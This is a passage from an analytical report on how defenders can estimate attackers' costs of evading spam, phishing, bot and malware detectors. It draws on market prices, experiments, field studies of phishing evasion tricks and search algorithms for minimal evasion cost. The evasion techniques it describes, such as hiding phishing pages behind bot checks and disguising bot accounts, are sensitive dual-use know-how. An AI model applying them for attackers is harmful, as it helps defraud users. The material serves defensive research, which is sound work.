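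The choice of scale also affects which detector looks best. With the weights above, the four-level detector scores slightly higher, at 0.106 against 0.104. If medium- and high-cost features both cost three times as much as negligible ones, it scores lower, at 0.078 against 0.090. An expert's ranking alone doesn't determine which weights are right, whether two low-cost changes together cost more than one medium-cost change, or whether either option costs less than the attacker gains.

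### Operator time and language models

A defender can estimate the cost of manual edits by timing someone who makes them and multiplying the time by a wage. If rewriting an email takes 6 minutes and the operator earns $5 an hour, the labour costs 50 cents. Researchers have used working time to build a cost schedule for phishing. The method works best for edits that leave the attack as effective as before. Deleting a link takes a second, but the attacker may lose every sale as a result. Timings also depend on who does the work, and a defender's staff may be slower than someone who edits phishing emails every day.

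Language models can sharply reduce the labour. Suppose a model rewrites the email and the operator spends 30 seconds checking it. Each rewrite then costs about 4 cents in labour plus the model's fee. If each delivered email is worth 30 cents, rewriting by hand loses money, but rewriting with the model is profitable as long as the fee is below about 26 cents. An operator who skips the check pays only the fee.

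Other costs may hardly change. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes how generative AI lets bots adapt their messages to sound more human and suit the accounts they address. It mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that held automated conversations this way. Each such account still needs a phone number to register. A defender who lowers the estimated cost of changing text should therefore keep the estimated cost of obtaining accounts the same unless that cost has also changed.

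To measure how a language model changes the cost of an edit, a defender can have an operator rewrite the same set of blocked messages with and without the model, and record the time, the fees and the share of rewrites that still make the original offer. The attacker also pays for failed rewrites, so if an attempt costs 10 cents and one in five works, each usable version costs 50 cents on average. The same calculation applies to malware, where a model may produce a program that no longer runs. The cost of an edit should not account for whether the rewrite gets past the detector, because that would count the detector's effect twice.

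### Market prices

Attackers buy much of what they need, so researchers can observe the prices or buy the same goods. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) monitored 27 merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts between June 2012 and April 2013. The typical price was $40 per thousand, according to an article by the RCMP, Canada's national police force. The security news site Krebs on Security (2013) gives a range of $10 to $200 per thousand, for accounts of varying age and quality. In active months, the 27 merchants appeared to have registered 10–20% of all accounts Twitter later flagged for spam, so their prices reflect a large part of the supply that spammers used.

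A defender can estimate the cost of a single feature from price differences. If a detector uses account age, the defender can compare the prices of new and old accounts that are otherwise alike. The average price of all accounts would hide that difference.

Newer figures cover a different product. When someone opens an account, many platforms text a code to a phone number, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index that tracks the daily price of such verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

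| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

The 10 cents for X covers only the verification step, while the 4 cents for a Twitter account in 2012–13 bought a finished account, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. A defender can't learn from either one what it costs to obtain an account with a long history and real followers.

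The listed price can also understate the true cost. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer pays 10 cents for every attempt, including failures, a verified account costs about 48 cents from the first provider and at most 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because many platforms block virtual numbers, while numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from ordinary ones.

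Attackers can also buy activity that detectors measure. The website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index cites a study from 2022–23 in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment cost 5 cents, 50 times as much as a like. A defender could use these prices directly in a linear cost function for a detector that counts likes and comments, at least for attackers who buy in similar quantities.

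The market price of an input, such as a verified account, is an upper limit on its cost to an attacker who has other ways to get it. Someone who owns thousands of SIM cards can verify an account for less than vendors charge. The price also doesn't include the losses when an input makes the attack less effective. For example, a scammer who buys a Japanese account to look trustworthy may reach fewer victims outside Japan.

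### One-off costs and scale

The more attacks share a one-off cost, the less it adds to each. If a tool costs F to build and each attack costs another v, the average cost of n attacks is F/n + v. Suppose a program that disguises malware costs $10,000 to build and 2 cents per file to run. The average cost is $10.02 per file for an attacker who disguises 1,000 files, but 3 cents for one who disguises a million.

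A cost table should list one-off costs separately from the costs per attack, because one-off costs affect only the decision to start attacking. Building the tool is worthwhile only if n(G − v) exceeds F, where n is the number of files disguised, G is the gain per file, v is the cost per file, and F is the one-off cost of the tool. If G is 12 cents, the attacker needs to disguise more than 100,000 files before a new detector makes the tool useless.

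Attackers can greatly reduce the cost of each fake account by spreading a one-off cost over many accounts. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (October 2025) reported that police had seized 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards, with more than 40,000 active cards. Dividing the 49 million accounts among those cards gives about 1,200 accounts per card. If a card costs $5, that is about 0.4 cents per account. The true figure is probably higher, because the network may have used and discarded many other cards.

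Renting turns a one-off cost into a cost per attack. The network in the Europol case rented out its equipment, so its customers could run scams without building a SIM farm. A small attacker may therefore have almost the same costs per account as a large one. A defender who assumes that every attacker builds its own equipment will underestimate the number of attackers.

The same sharing of costs explains why prices differ between platforms. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram. Revenue from less popular platforms is then mostly profit, so vendors can sell those verifications for very little. A small platform may therefore gain little protection from requiring a phone number, even in a country where SIM cards are expensive.

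### Inferring costs from what attackers change

An attacker's choice of edit reveals something about its costs. In the earlier spam-filter example, the spammer could get through by dropping the product name and adding office text, dropping the link and adding office text, or dropping both the name and the link. Suppose the defender doesn't know the costs but sees the spammer drop the name and add office text. If the spammer knew all the options and chose the best one, three things follow:

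- Dropping the name and adding office text together cost no more than the gain.
- Dropping the name costs no more than dropping the link, or the spammer would have dropped the link instead.
- Adding office text costs no more than dropping the link, or the spammer would have dropped the link and the name.

The original costs of $4, $6 and $1 fit these limits, but so do costs of $1, $7 and $6. To narrow the limits, the defender needs to see how the spammer responds to different filters. For example, if the filter stops giving credit for office text and the spammer drops both the name and the link, those two changes together must also cost no more than the gain.

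Several other causes can produce the same pattern. The spammer may not have known that dropping the link would work. The product may have become more profitable when the filter changed, so the spammer now accepts edits that would have lost money before. Attackers with high costs may have given up, leaving only messages from those with low costs, so the defender will underestimate the average cost. The defender can't tell these explanations apart using only data from before and after a single filter update.

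### Paying people to change a feature

An experiment can separate costs from payoffs by varying the reward at random. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports such an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use phone data to set credit limits and have lost money to people who learned to game them. The participants were app users paid to change their behaviour, not criminals.

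The cost model is a squared distance with a separate cost for each feature. Changing a behaviour by d units from its usual level costs ½cd², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. If the app pays a reward of β per unit, the participant's net benefit, βd − ½cd², is highest when d = β/c. The researchers can therefore estimate c by dividing β by the change it produces.

In some weeks participants received a flat payment however they used their phones. In others the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, or deducted money for it. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random, because if they had offered more to people who already made many calls, they could have mistaken those people's habits for a response. They then compared each person's behaviour with that person's usual level, adjusting for changes that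 affected everyone in the same week.

The table shows some of the estimates, with the weekly change that the formula predicts for a reward of 1 cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 more |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 more |
| Number of people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 more |

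Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones, which require someone else to act. Under a squared distance, each further unit costs more than the last, so c isn't a price per unit. Two extra calls cost ½ × 0.48 × 2², or about 1 cent, while ten cost 24 cents. A linear formula with 0.48 as the price of a call would give 4.8 cents for ten calls, a fifth of the correct amount.

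The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists cost estimates for 64 behaviours. Almost half are below 10, but the highest is about 184 billion, for each percentage point of time spent within half a kilometre of the research centre. That estimate is so high because the experiment detected almost no response. Taken literally, it would mean that increasing the share by one percentage point costs a participant $920 million. The estimation method pushes uncertain costs towards infinity, so a very high value can reflect a lack of evidence as well as real difficulty. A defender who treats such a feature as impossible to change may rely on it too much. The units also differ, so the cost of a call can't be compared directly with the cost of a second of average call length.

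People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average. When differences not explained by the survey answers are included, someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. A single cost for each feature leaves out this variation.

The quadratic form fitted reasonably well, since behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward. Participants seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, but the researchers had few observations of deductions. Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another. For example, paying for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts sent, perhaps because people asked their contacts to ring. The researchers couldn't estimate most of these links precisely and set them all to zero, so the final model, like other additive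 costs, handles linked features poorly.

They then tested whether the cost estimates were good enough to improve a prediction rule. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. Some participants faced a standard rule and others faced one adjusted for the estimated costs. When participants could see the formula, the typical error in the payment was $4.64 with the standard rules and $4.13 with the adjusted ones. The improvement was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone. The researchers had favoured characteristics for which the two kinds of rule differed, so the average gain elsewhere may be smaller.

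The cost model had predicted errors of $7.78 for the standard rules and $4.02 for the adjusted ones. The prediction for the adjusted rules was nearly right, but the one for the standard rules was much too high. So even when costs are measured on the same population, a cost model can correctly predict which rule will do better but not by how much.

The estimates measure the cost of changing a feature when people know the reward for it. When participants knew only that they would be paid for looking like a high earner, 61% of the estimated effects went against the direction the rule rewarded. When they saw the formula, about three-quarters went in the rewarded direction. An attacker who has to discover how a detector works has an extra cost that this experiment doesn't measure.

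Fraudsters may also have very different costs from the participants, who each used their own phone and ran no legal risk. A fraudster can automate texts or buy accounts in bulk, but may lose the accounts if caught. The method is easier to reuse in other settings than the cost estimates are. Björkegren and colleagues show how to apply it when a rule is already in use and people have adapted to it. Researchers must then estimate costs and natural behaviour together, and they still need random variation in how much the rule rewards each feature.

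A bank could create this variation by applying slightly different fraud rules to different groups of accounts, though some groups would be less well protected and fraudsters would need time to notice the differences. The bank might also see each fraudster only once. To imitate this, Björkegren and colleagues kept one randomly chosen reward week per participant and repeated this many times. The averaged estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the original estimates, but a bank would have only one such sample, so its estimates would be less reliable.

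### Guessed and measured costs

Because a survey is much cheaper than an experiment, the researchers also tested whether people could guess the results. They told 171 people (158 workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk and 13 specialists) how often a typical participant did something in a normal week, then asked how often that person would do it for a given reward. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported a correlation of 0.75 from 177 people and suggested that expert surveys might be a workable substitute for experiments, an idea that the revised figure supports much less.

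The respondents mainly underestimated how much the costs differed. For seven behaviours that the appendix compares, the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest, but the highest survey cost was only about 1.5 times the lowest. Respondents correctly put sending texts among the easiest changes. But they thought receiving texts was harder than making calls, when it was almost as easy as sending texts.

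Some of this bunching may come from how the researchers calculated the costs. They computed a cost from each answer and averaged the results. They treated anyone who predicted no change as predicting a change of 0.001, which implies a cost of 1,000 times the reward. A few such answers can dominate the average for every behaviour. A defender who runs a similar survey could average the predicted changes before computing the cost, or use the median answer.

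Poor guesses at these costs can still be useful. In simulations, rules based on the survey costs clearly beat the standard rule for income and did very slightly worse for intelligence.

### Why a cost table needs a date

Prices for attackers' inputs can change within weeks. The Cambridge researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, probably because people can use an account there without revealing the country where it was registered. On some platforms, a price collected just before an election may therefore be too high for the rest of the year.

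Laws can remove an input from the market. Russia was the cheapest of the five countries in the price table, at 8 cents per verification, but vendors had suspended Russian verifications by September 2025, after the country banned people from registering accounts for others. If a detector checks an account's country, an attacker who wants to appear Russian must now pay whatever the remaining sources charge. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, which could raise the British price from 10 cents.

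Expert rankings also go out of date. Chen and colleagues rated adding hashtags and mentions as less suspicious than sending more tweets, partly because a 140-character limit, which no longer applies, restricted how many would fit in a tweet. Analysts who record the reason for each rating can find the ones that a change like this affects.

For measured prices, the defender should record the date, country, platform, supplier, quantity and success rate. Björkegren and colleagues suggest also building costs up from their components, such as the price of a phone call. If the price of calls falls, the defender can then update the cost of every feature that depends on calls without repeating the experiment. Similarly, if a table lists the labour, fees and failure rate of a rewrite separately, the defender can replace those three numbers when a better language model appears and keep the estimate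 of lost sales.

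## Do attackers behave as the cost models assume?

The best-response rule assumes that an attacker finds the lowest-cost change that gets past the detector. The defender's error rate depends on a weaker condition, that the attacker finds any such change costing less than the gain. In the earlier spam-filter example, two of the spammer's seven possible edits are profitable, one costing $5 and the other $7. Suppose a spammer who doesn't know the filter tests three of the seven at random, at no cost. The chance of finding the $5 edit is 43%, but the chance of finding at least one profitable edit is 71%. Under the best-response rule, every spammer would get through with the $5 edit. With random testing, 29% are blocked or give up, and another 29% send the $7 version.

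### An experiment with a spam filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, studied how people search for ways past a filter. They recruited 265 workers on Mechanical Turk, who completed 482 tasks. In each task, a participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and submitted 20 rewritten versions, the first five for practice, trying to evade the filter while staying close to the original. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate.

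Ke and colleagues randomly varied the filter and the scoring rule. In some tasks the filter reversed its decision 10% of the time. The scoring rule was either the linear cost or the equivalence-class cost, which doesn't penalize replacing a word with a synonym or with a string that differs by one or two characters. Participants didn't know how the filter worked or which rule applied. After each submission, they learned only whether it had passed and, if so, its score.

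A message that passed at cost c scored 100e^(−1.5c), and a blocked one scored zero. This score is the shrinking gain described earlier, with δ = 1.5. Participants earned $1 plus 4 cents for each point of their best score. Since passing at any cost scored more than being blocked, the experiment can't show when an attacker would decide that evasion isn't worth it.

The table gives average scores, rescaled so that the worst result for each email is 10 and the best is 100. The last column shows the predictions of a model that Ke and colleagues fitted to the participants' behaviour.

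| Filter | Scoring rule | Average score | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Linear | 24.02 | 28.63 |
| Reliable | Substitution-aware | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| Reliable | Both | 26.87 | 29.94 |
| 10% reversed | Linear | 19.98 | 20.51 |
| 10% reversed | Substitution-aware | 20.58 | 21.08 |
| 10% reversed | Both | 20.29 | 20.75 |

The typical score was far below the best anyone achieved on the same email. Part of the gap probably reflects participants' early experiments, which lower their averages. But practice didn't close the gap. Participants learned to get blocked less often, but the scores of the messages that passed showed little sign of improving.

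The reliable filter blocked 77% of submissions and the noisy one blocked 82%. This difference understates how much the noise hurt participants. If they had written equally good emails in both conditions, reversing decisions at random should have cut the share blocked from 77% to about 72%, because the filter blocked most submissions to begin with. If the 82% counts decisions after the reversals, a reliable filter would have blocked about 90% of the emails written for the noisy one.

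Misleading feedback seems to be the cause. After a reversed decision, the odds that the filter would block the next submission were more than 20 times higher, and each earlier reversal multiplied those odds by about 1.5. Most reversals probably passed an email that the filter would normally have blocked, and the participant then built on a version that didn't work. Ke and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to real filters, balanced against the loss of accuracy. At the 10% noise rate they tested, an otherwise perfect filter would block one genuine email in ten.

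### How participants edited the emails

Participants made an average of nearly 48 edits per submission with the reliable filter and 45.86 with the noisy one, counting added and deleted words. Synonyms accounted for less than 3% of edits and character substitutions for more than 45%. Some of these substitutions were accidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two. But more than 22% of the two-character substitutions produced strings that aren't in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling. A defender who groups substitute words into classes should therefore include similar spellings as well as synonyms.

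The substitution-aware rule raised scores by 25% with the reliable filter. The increase with the noisy filter was only 3% and was not statistically significant. Participants facing the noisy filter used fewer substitutions (47% of edits versus 52%), so they benefited less from a rule that made substitutions free.

Participants spent longer on a submission, and did better, after their score had improved. They spent less time after several blocked submissions in a row, although a best-responding attacker would have had just as much reason to keep looking. Participants also did worse on emails in which the filter used more of the words as features, though the experiment included only ten emails. This agrees with Li and Vorobeychik's simulations, in which dropping features could help the attacker.

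The fitted model has no cost function. For each of the filter's 500 words, a separate classifier predicts whether the participant will add or remove it, based on the previous two submissions, their results and the participant's demographics. Other classifiers predict whether the participant will replace a deleted word with a substitute. Average accuracy was over 97%, but most words probably stay the same from one submission to the next, so a model that always predicted no change might also score well. The simulated scores are a better test, and they reproduce the effect of noise. However, with a reliable filter, the simulated advantage of the substitution-aware rule was 10%, while the actual advantage was 25%. Because the model describes participants' habits rather than their goals, a defender can't use it to predict how people would react to different costs.

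The experiment's main limit is that Ke and colleagues set the cost function through the payment. The results show how well people search for a low-cost change when someone else sets the costs, but not what a misspelling or a missing sales phrase costs a real spammer. The participants also weren't spammers, and they had to work out their costs from their scores, whereas a spammer can see how many sales each version brings in.

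### What real phishers change

Field evidence has the opposite weakness, because it shows the changes attackers made but rarely the alternatives they considered. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines pages from a security company's phishing detector, which compares images of web pages with those of known brands. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The most common changes were restyling the brand's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving the name out (16). Some pages combined several changes.

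An attacker can make all these changes without calculating gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the detector's score. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades. But the researchers' method would have missed many sophisticated attacks. They chose pages by eye, so they could overlook changes too small to see. They also started from pages the detector had classified with low confidence, so they never saw any it had confidently classified as legitimate. They acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients. Their evidence that crude changes are common therefore doesn't show that thorough attackers are rare. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no concrete evidence of gradient use in network intrusions, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it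 adds little independent support.

Crude changes can also make an attack less effective. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people web pages, including some altered to evade the researchers' own detector, and asked which were phishing. Typos made phishing easier to spot, while adding footer images, showing the password as the user types it, or changing the background made no clear difference. A real phisher who used the misspellings that Ke and colleagues' participants favoured would therefore probably have fooled fewer people. Yuan and colleagues told participants to look for phishing, so ordinary users might notice less.

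People also found it easier to spot real evasive pages from Apruzzese and colleagues' collection than unaltered phishing pages, so phishers may be losing more victims than they need to. But those pages had evaded a different detector, which might have caught the less noticeable changes that Yuan and colleagues tested. Real phishers may also have had no better option, or may have built poor copies.

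### Hiding the page instead of changing it

Many phishers avoid detection by keeping the detector from seeing the page. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied malicious emails that passed the filters of five companies between January and October 2024 and that employees then reported. Of 1,267 messages designed to steal login details, 74.4% led to a page protected by Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that blocks bots, including many security scanners. Another 35 emails had QR codes with extra characters before the web address. Phones ignored these characters, but two of the three leading email security products tested failed to find the link.

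*PhishLumos* (2025) found similar tactics in phishing addresses reported in Japan between January 2023 and March 2025. Of the cases where automated tools couldn't retrieve clear phishing content, 38.8% involved disguised or redirected pages and 37.6% involved pages that were inaccessible or blocked scanners. Hosts may have taken down some of the inaccessible pages. An additive cost function would overstate the cost of hiding a page, as it would for pasting code into malware, because hiding a page may take only a free service and a few lines of code.

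Other tricks are closer to the edits in the cost models. At least 270 of the emails that Boulila and colleagues studied had long random text after the fraudulent request, like the office text in the spam-filter example. On 167 pages, a script shifted all the colours slightly, perhaps to defeat detectors that compare images.

The age of the phishers' domains is a rough test of whether the phishers aim for a known threshold. Several security firms treat a domain as new for its first 90 days. The median domain was only about 24 days old when its email arrived, whereas ages would cluster just above 90 days if phishers knew about this rule and had to get past it. Since these emails got through, the 90-day rule can't have been decisive in most cases. Phishers seem to wait because an older domain generally looks safer, without knowing exactly how long is enough.

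They also combine precautions. About a quarter of the login-stealing messages used Google's reCAPTCHA, usually after Turnstile. One check may have been enough, but adding the other cost the phisher almost nothing, and the phisher couldn't know which would work. Boulila and colleagues couldn't tell which trick had got an email through either. Many phishers may not search for changes at all. Boulila and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,871 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building phishing sites, in which 90% of kits shared at least 90% of their code with others. For someone who uses a kit, the cost of evasion is the cost of obtaining the kit, however many features its author had to change.

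### Detectors that attackers can't study

A best-responding attacker knows the detector, but real attackers often can't learn much about it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's spam defences. The layers check whether a program is acting automatically, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether it behaves like a spammer's account, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post can get different responses.

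A model that covers only changes to the content will therefore underestimate the cost of spamming Facebook, because it leaves out the cost of accounts, slower posting and failed attempts. It may also overestimate how closely the content matches the best response, since a spammer who doesn't know which layer of the defences caught the spam may change the wrong thing. This evidence describes how one company built its defences and doesn't measure how spammers respond to them.

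### Skilled and automated search

A 2021 contest shows how skilled attackers behave when someone else sets the costs. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but passed seven detectors, for up to 70 points. Ties went to whoever had made the fewest queries to the detectors. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), an account by the company that supplied the detectors, reports that four of the nine entrants scored 70, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Making many queries did not guarantee a high score, as the entrant who made the most, 110,222, scored only 3 points.

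The winners, a team from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that a rival had needed only 343. Instead they encoded each phishing page, mixed the code with text from the Bible and used a script to rebuild the page in the browser. The third-placed contestant searched a list of popular websites for a page that passed all seven detectors, found Adobe's homepage and hid the phishing pages inside it. Both solutions changed a great deal of the page's code but little or nothing that the victim would see, which does not resemble a search for the smallest change to the ideal instance.

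The query count was also a poor measure of the total cost. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the winning pair submitted their last entry on day 42. Calendar time exaggerates the difference, because the winners waited to see how others were doing. But Apruzzese and colleagues are right that query counts leave out labour and expertise. They reviewed 88 research papers on attacks and defences. According to their conference slides, only three gave a cost in dollars and none measured human effort.

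When Ke and colleagues ran their experiment, they assumed that evasion was largely manual because they knew of no general tools for automating it. Such tools now exist. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes optimization methods that can generate evasive inputs automatically and at scale. The software documentation of Dreadnode, a vendor of security-testing tools, lists an attack that searches for the fewest word edits that change a text classifier's output, which is the best response under a linear cost with equal weights.

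In their work on retraining, Li and colleagues used Ke and colleagues' data to compare human and automated attacks. People were much less successful, so Li and colleagues suggest that automated attacks overstate the risk in many settings. But the automated attacker could calculate the filter's score for any email, while participants had 20 attempts and limited feedback, so the gap reflects better information as well as a more thorough search. The automated attacker also used a fixed optimization procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how well an AI agent that can invent new tricks would do.

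*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested an attack that uses gradients to pick promising changes and then tries several of them at each step. Trying more changes per step raised the success rate, but with diminishing returns. If an automated search that uses little compute already gets close to the minimal evasion cost, a best-response model will describe automated attackers better than it described Ke and colleagues' participants.

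### Best response as a worst case

A defender can reply that the model doesn't have to describe attackers accurately, because incomplete search can only reduce the number who get through. This is true for a fixed detector under certain conditions. If a real attacker finds a change that passes and costs less than the gain, the minimal evasion cost is also below the gain, so the model already counts that attacker as evading.

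This guarantee fails if the attacker has options that the model leaves out. Evasion can be unprofitable in a model that allows only changes to a page's text and images, while a real phisher can evade detection by putting the page behind a bot check. Field evidence suggests that omitted options are a more serious problem than imperfect search, because many real attacks work by hiding content or wrapping it in something benign.

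It also fails if the defender's search is worse than the attacker's. Li and colleagues, who approximate the attacker's best response, warn that their guarantee for retraining no longer holds if real attackers find better solutions. They reduce this risk by restarting the search from many random points, but this can't find attacks that rely on changes the search doesn't allow.

Attackers may also depart from the model because they misjudge their gain. If evading the filter costs at least $5 and a delivered batch is worth $4, the model predicts that the spammer gives up. A spammer who wrongly expects to earn $8 will evade the filter anyway, and the spam will arrive even though the spammer loses money. A defender who relies on deterrence therefore needs an upper bound on what attackers expect to gain.

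The guarantee applies to a detector that the defender evaluates against every possible attack, but not to one designed to recognize the predicted edit. For example, one unnecessary word can get a message past Dalvi and colleagues' adapted filter, so an attacker can benefit from searching badly.

Even when the guarantee holds, a defender who relies on it can choose the wrong detector. Suppose a defender would lose 100 with a lenient filter if every spammer evaded it, and 40 from extra false positives with a strict filter that stops all spam. Under a best-response model, the strict filter is better. But if only 30% of spammers find a profitable edit, the defender loses only 30 with the lenient filter, which is then the better choice. A defender who expects attackers to improve may still prefer the strict filter, because one working edit can spread to other spammers through a shared kit.

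Defenders can check the guarantee against attacks that have already succeeded. They can take a real evasive email, identify the original if possible, and calculate the cost of the change with the model's formula. If that cost is lower than the minimum the model computed, the search missed a lower-cost change or the model wrongly excluded it. If it is higher, the attacker may have searched badly, or the formula may misstate the attacker's costs.

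## Computing what evasion costs against a given detector

After listing the possible changes and their costs, the defender computes the minimal evasion cost for a sample of malicious inputs. The knapsack method described earlier does this for linear detectors with additive costs. A more general method searches for the lowest-cost path through a graph and works with any detector the defender can run.

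Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, represent the possible inputs as the nodes of a graph. An edge leads from one input to another if the attacker can turn the first into the second with a single change, and the edge's weight is the cost of that change. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest total weight of any path from the ideal instance to an input that the detector passes. The defender can rule out an impossible change by leaving out its edge. An edge can also stand for one action that changes several features, so the graph can handle substitutes and linked features.

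### Tracing the search

Uniform-cost search finds the lowest-cost sequence of changes that evades the detector. It keeps a list of inputs it has reached but not yet tested, with the cost of reaching each. At each step it removes the lowest-cost input from the list and runs the detector on it. If the input evades detection, the search stops and returns that input's cost. Otherwise it adds to the list every input one further change away, with its cost.

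In the earlier spam-filter example, dropping the product name costs $4, dropping the link costs $6 and adding office text costs $1. The filter flags any message that scores 2 or more.

| Step | Message tested | Cost | Score | Result | Added to the list, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideal instance | 0 | 5 | Flagged | Office text (1); no name (4); no link (6) |
| 2 | Office text | 1 | 3 | Flagged | Office text, no name (5); office text, no link (7) |
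| 3 | No name | 4 | 2 | Flagged | No name, no link (10) |
| 4 | Office text, no name | 5 | 0 | Passes | – |

The search tests four of the eight possible messages. It can skip the rest because every message still on the list costs at least 6, and further changes can't lower that as long as no change has a negative cost. The search must also test each message when it takes it off the list. If it tested messages as it added them, it could try "office text, no link" at step 2 and wrongly return 7.

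### When exact search becomes too slow

With 30 features that each take three values, there are about 206 trillion possible inputs, but the search usually stops long before testing them all. If the attacker can change each feature to either of its other two values, 1,801 inputs are within two feature changes of the start and about 473,000 are within four. Exact search is therefore fast against a weak detector but takes longer as the detector gets stronger. Proving that the attacker can't evade at all may require testing every input within the attacker's budget.

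The search also has to record which inputs it has tested, because making the same changes in a different order produces the same input. In an example from Kulynych and colleagues, two features can each move up to 30 steps, which gives at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 different inputs. They estimate that a full search could take 36 years, but they count every route to an input separately.

A* search saves time by adding a lower bound on the attacker's remaining cost to each input's cost so far. For a linear detector, the distance to the decision boundary gives such a bound. When Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a Twitter-bot detector, A* examined up to 32 times fewer inputs than uniform-cost search and still found the minimum cost. Multiplying the bound by 5 cut the running time about a thousandfold. With that change, the cost found is guaranteed only to be at most five times the minimum, but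 in their basic test it always equaled the minimum.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph prove in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that, for detectors made of many decision trees, even deciding whether any input gets a given verdict is NP-complete. They therefore compute the minimum evasion cost with an integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each distinct question in the trees, such as whether a domain is older than a year, gets one of these variables. The conditions keep the answers consistent and force the total score past the threshold, and a solver minimizes the cost subject to them. This can still be slow, and *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that solving time rises steeply with the depth and number of trees.

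Greedy search is faster because it follows only the most promising change at each step. The version that Kireev and colleagues used usually found the minimum-cost evasion, but occasionally returned one that cost over 100 times as much. Greedy search can also fail when changes work only in combination. Suppose a detector passes a page only if the page has both a trusted certificate and a form that sends data to its own domain, and each change costs 1. If the detector returns only a verdict, neither change alone affects the output, so a greedy search may give up. Uniform-cost search finds the pair at a cost of 2. The cost of any evasion found is an upper limit on the minimal cost, so a poor search makes a detector look harder to evade than it is.

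### Disguising a Twitter bot

Kulynych and colleagues also ran the search with prices in dollars. Online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and 2.5 cents for a like or retweet. The simulated attacker could buy any of these but could not remove existing ones. The test covered 41 accounts that a linear detector with 88% accuracy had flagged as bots.

| Attacker's goal | Accounts it can disguise | Average minimal cost | Highest minimal cost |
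|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the detector | 70% | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| Pass with at least 75% confidence | 19% | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The highest cost fell when the goal became harder. An account can't be cheaper to disguise under the stricter goal, so the $281.60 account must have become impossible to disguise and was left out of the figures. The average cost of successful evasions can likewise fall when a defender improves a detector, if the accounts that were most expensive to disguise can no longer be disguised at all.

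### Phishing websites

The fullest example of the method is *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026), which uses a public collection of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, each coded as looking like phishing (−1), neutral (0) or legitimate (+1). The simulated attacker can only move features towards +1.

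Allagan and colleagues based the costs on how long a change takes. A change the operator can make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes weeks costs four. They chose this scale because earlier research found that the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours.

| Feature group | Examples | Cost of one step | Cost from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, forms, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
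| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, Google listing | 3 | 6 |
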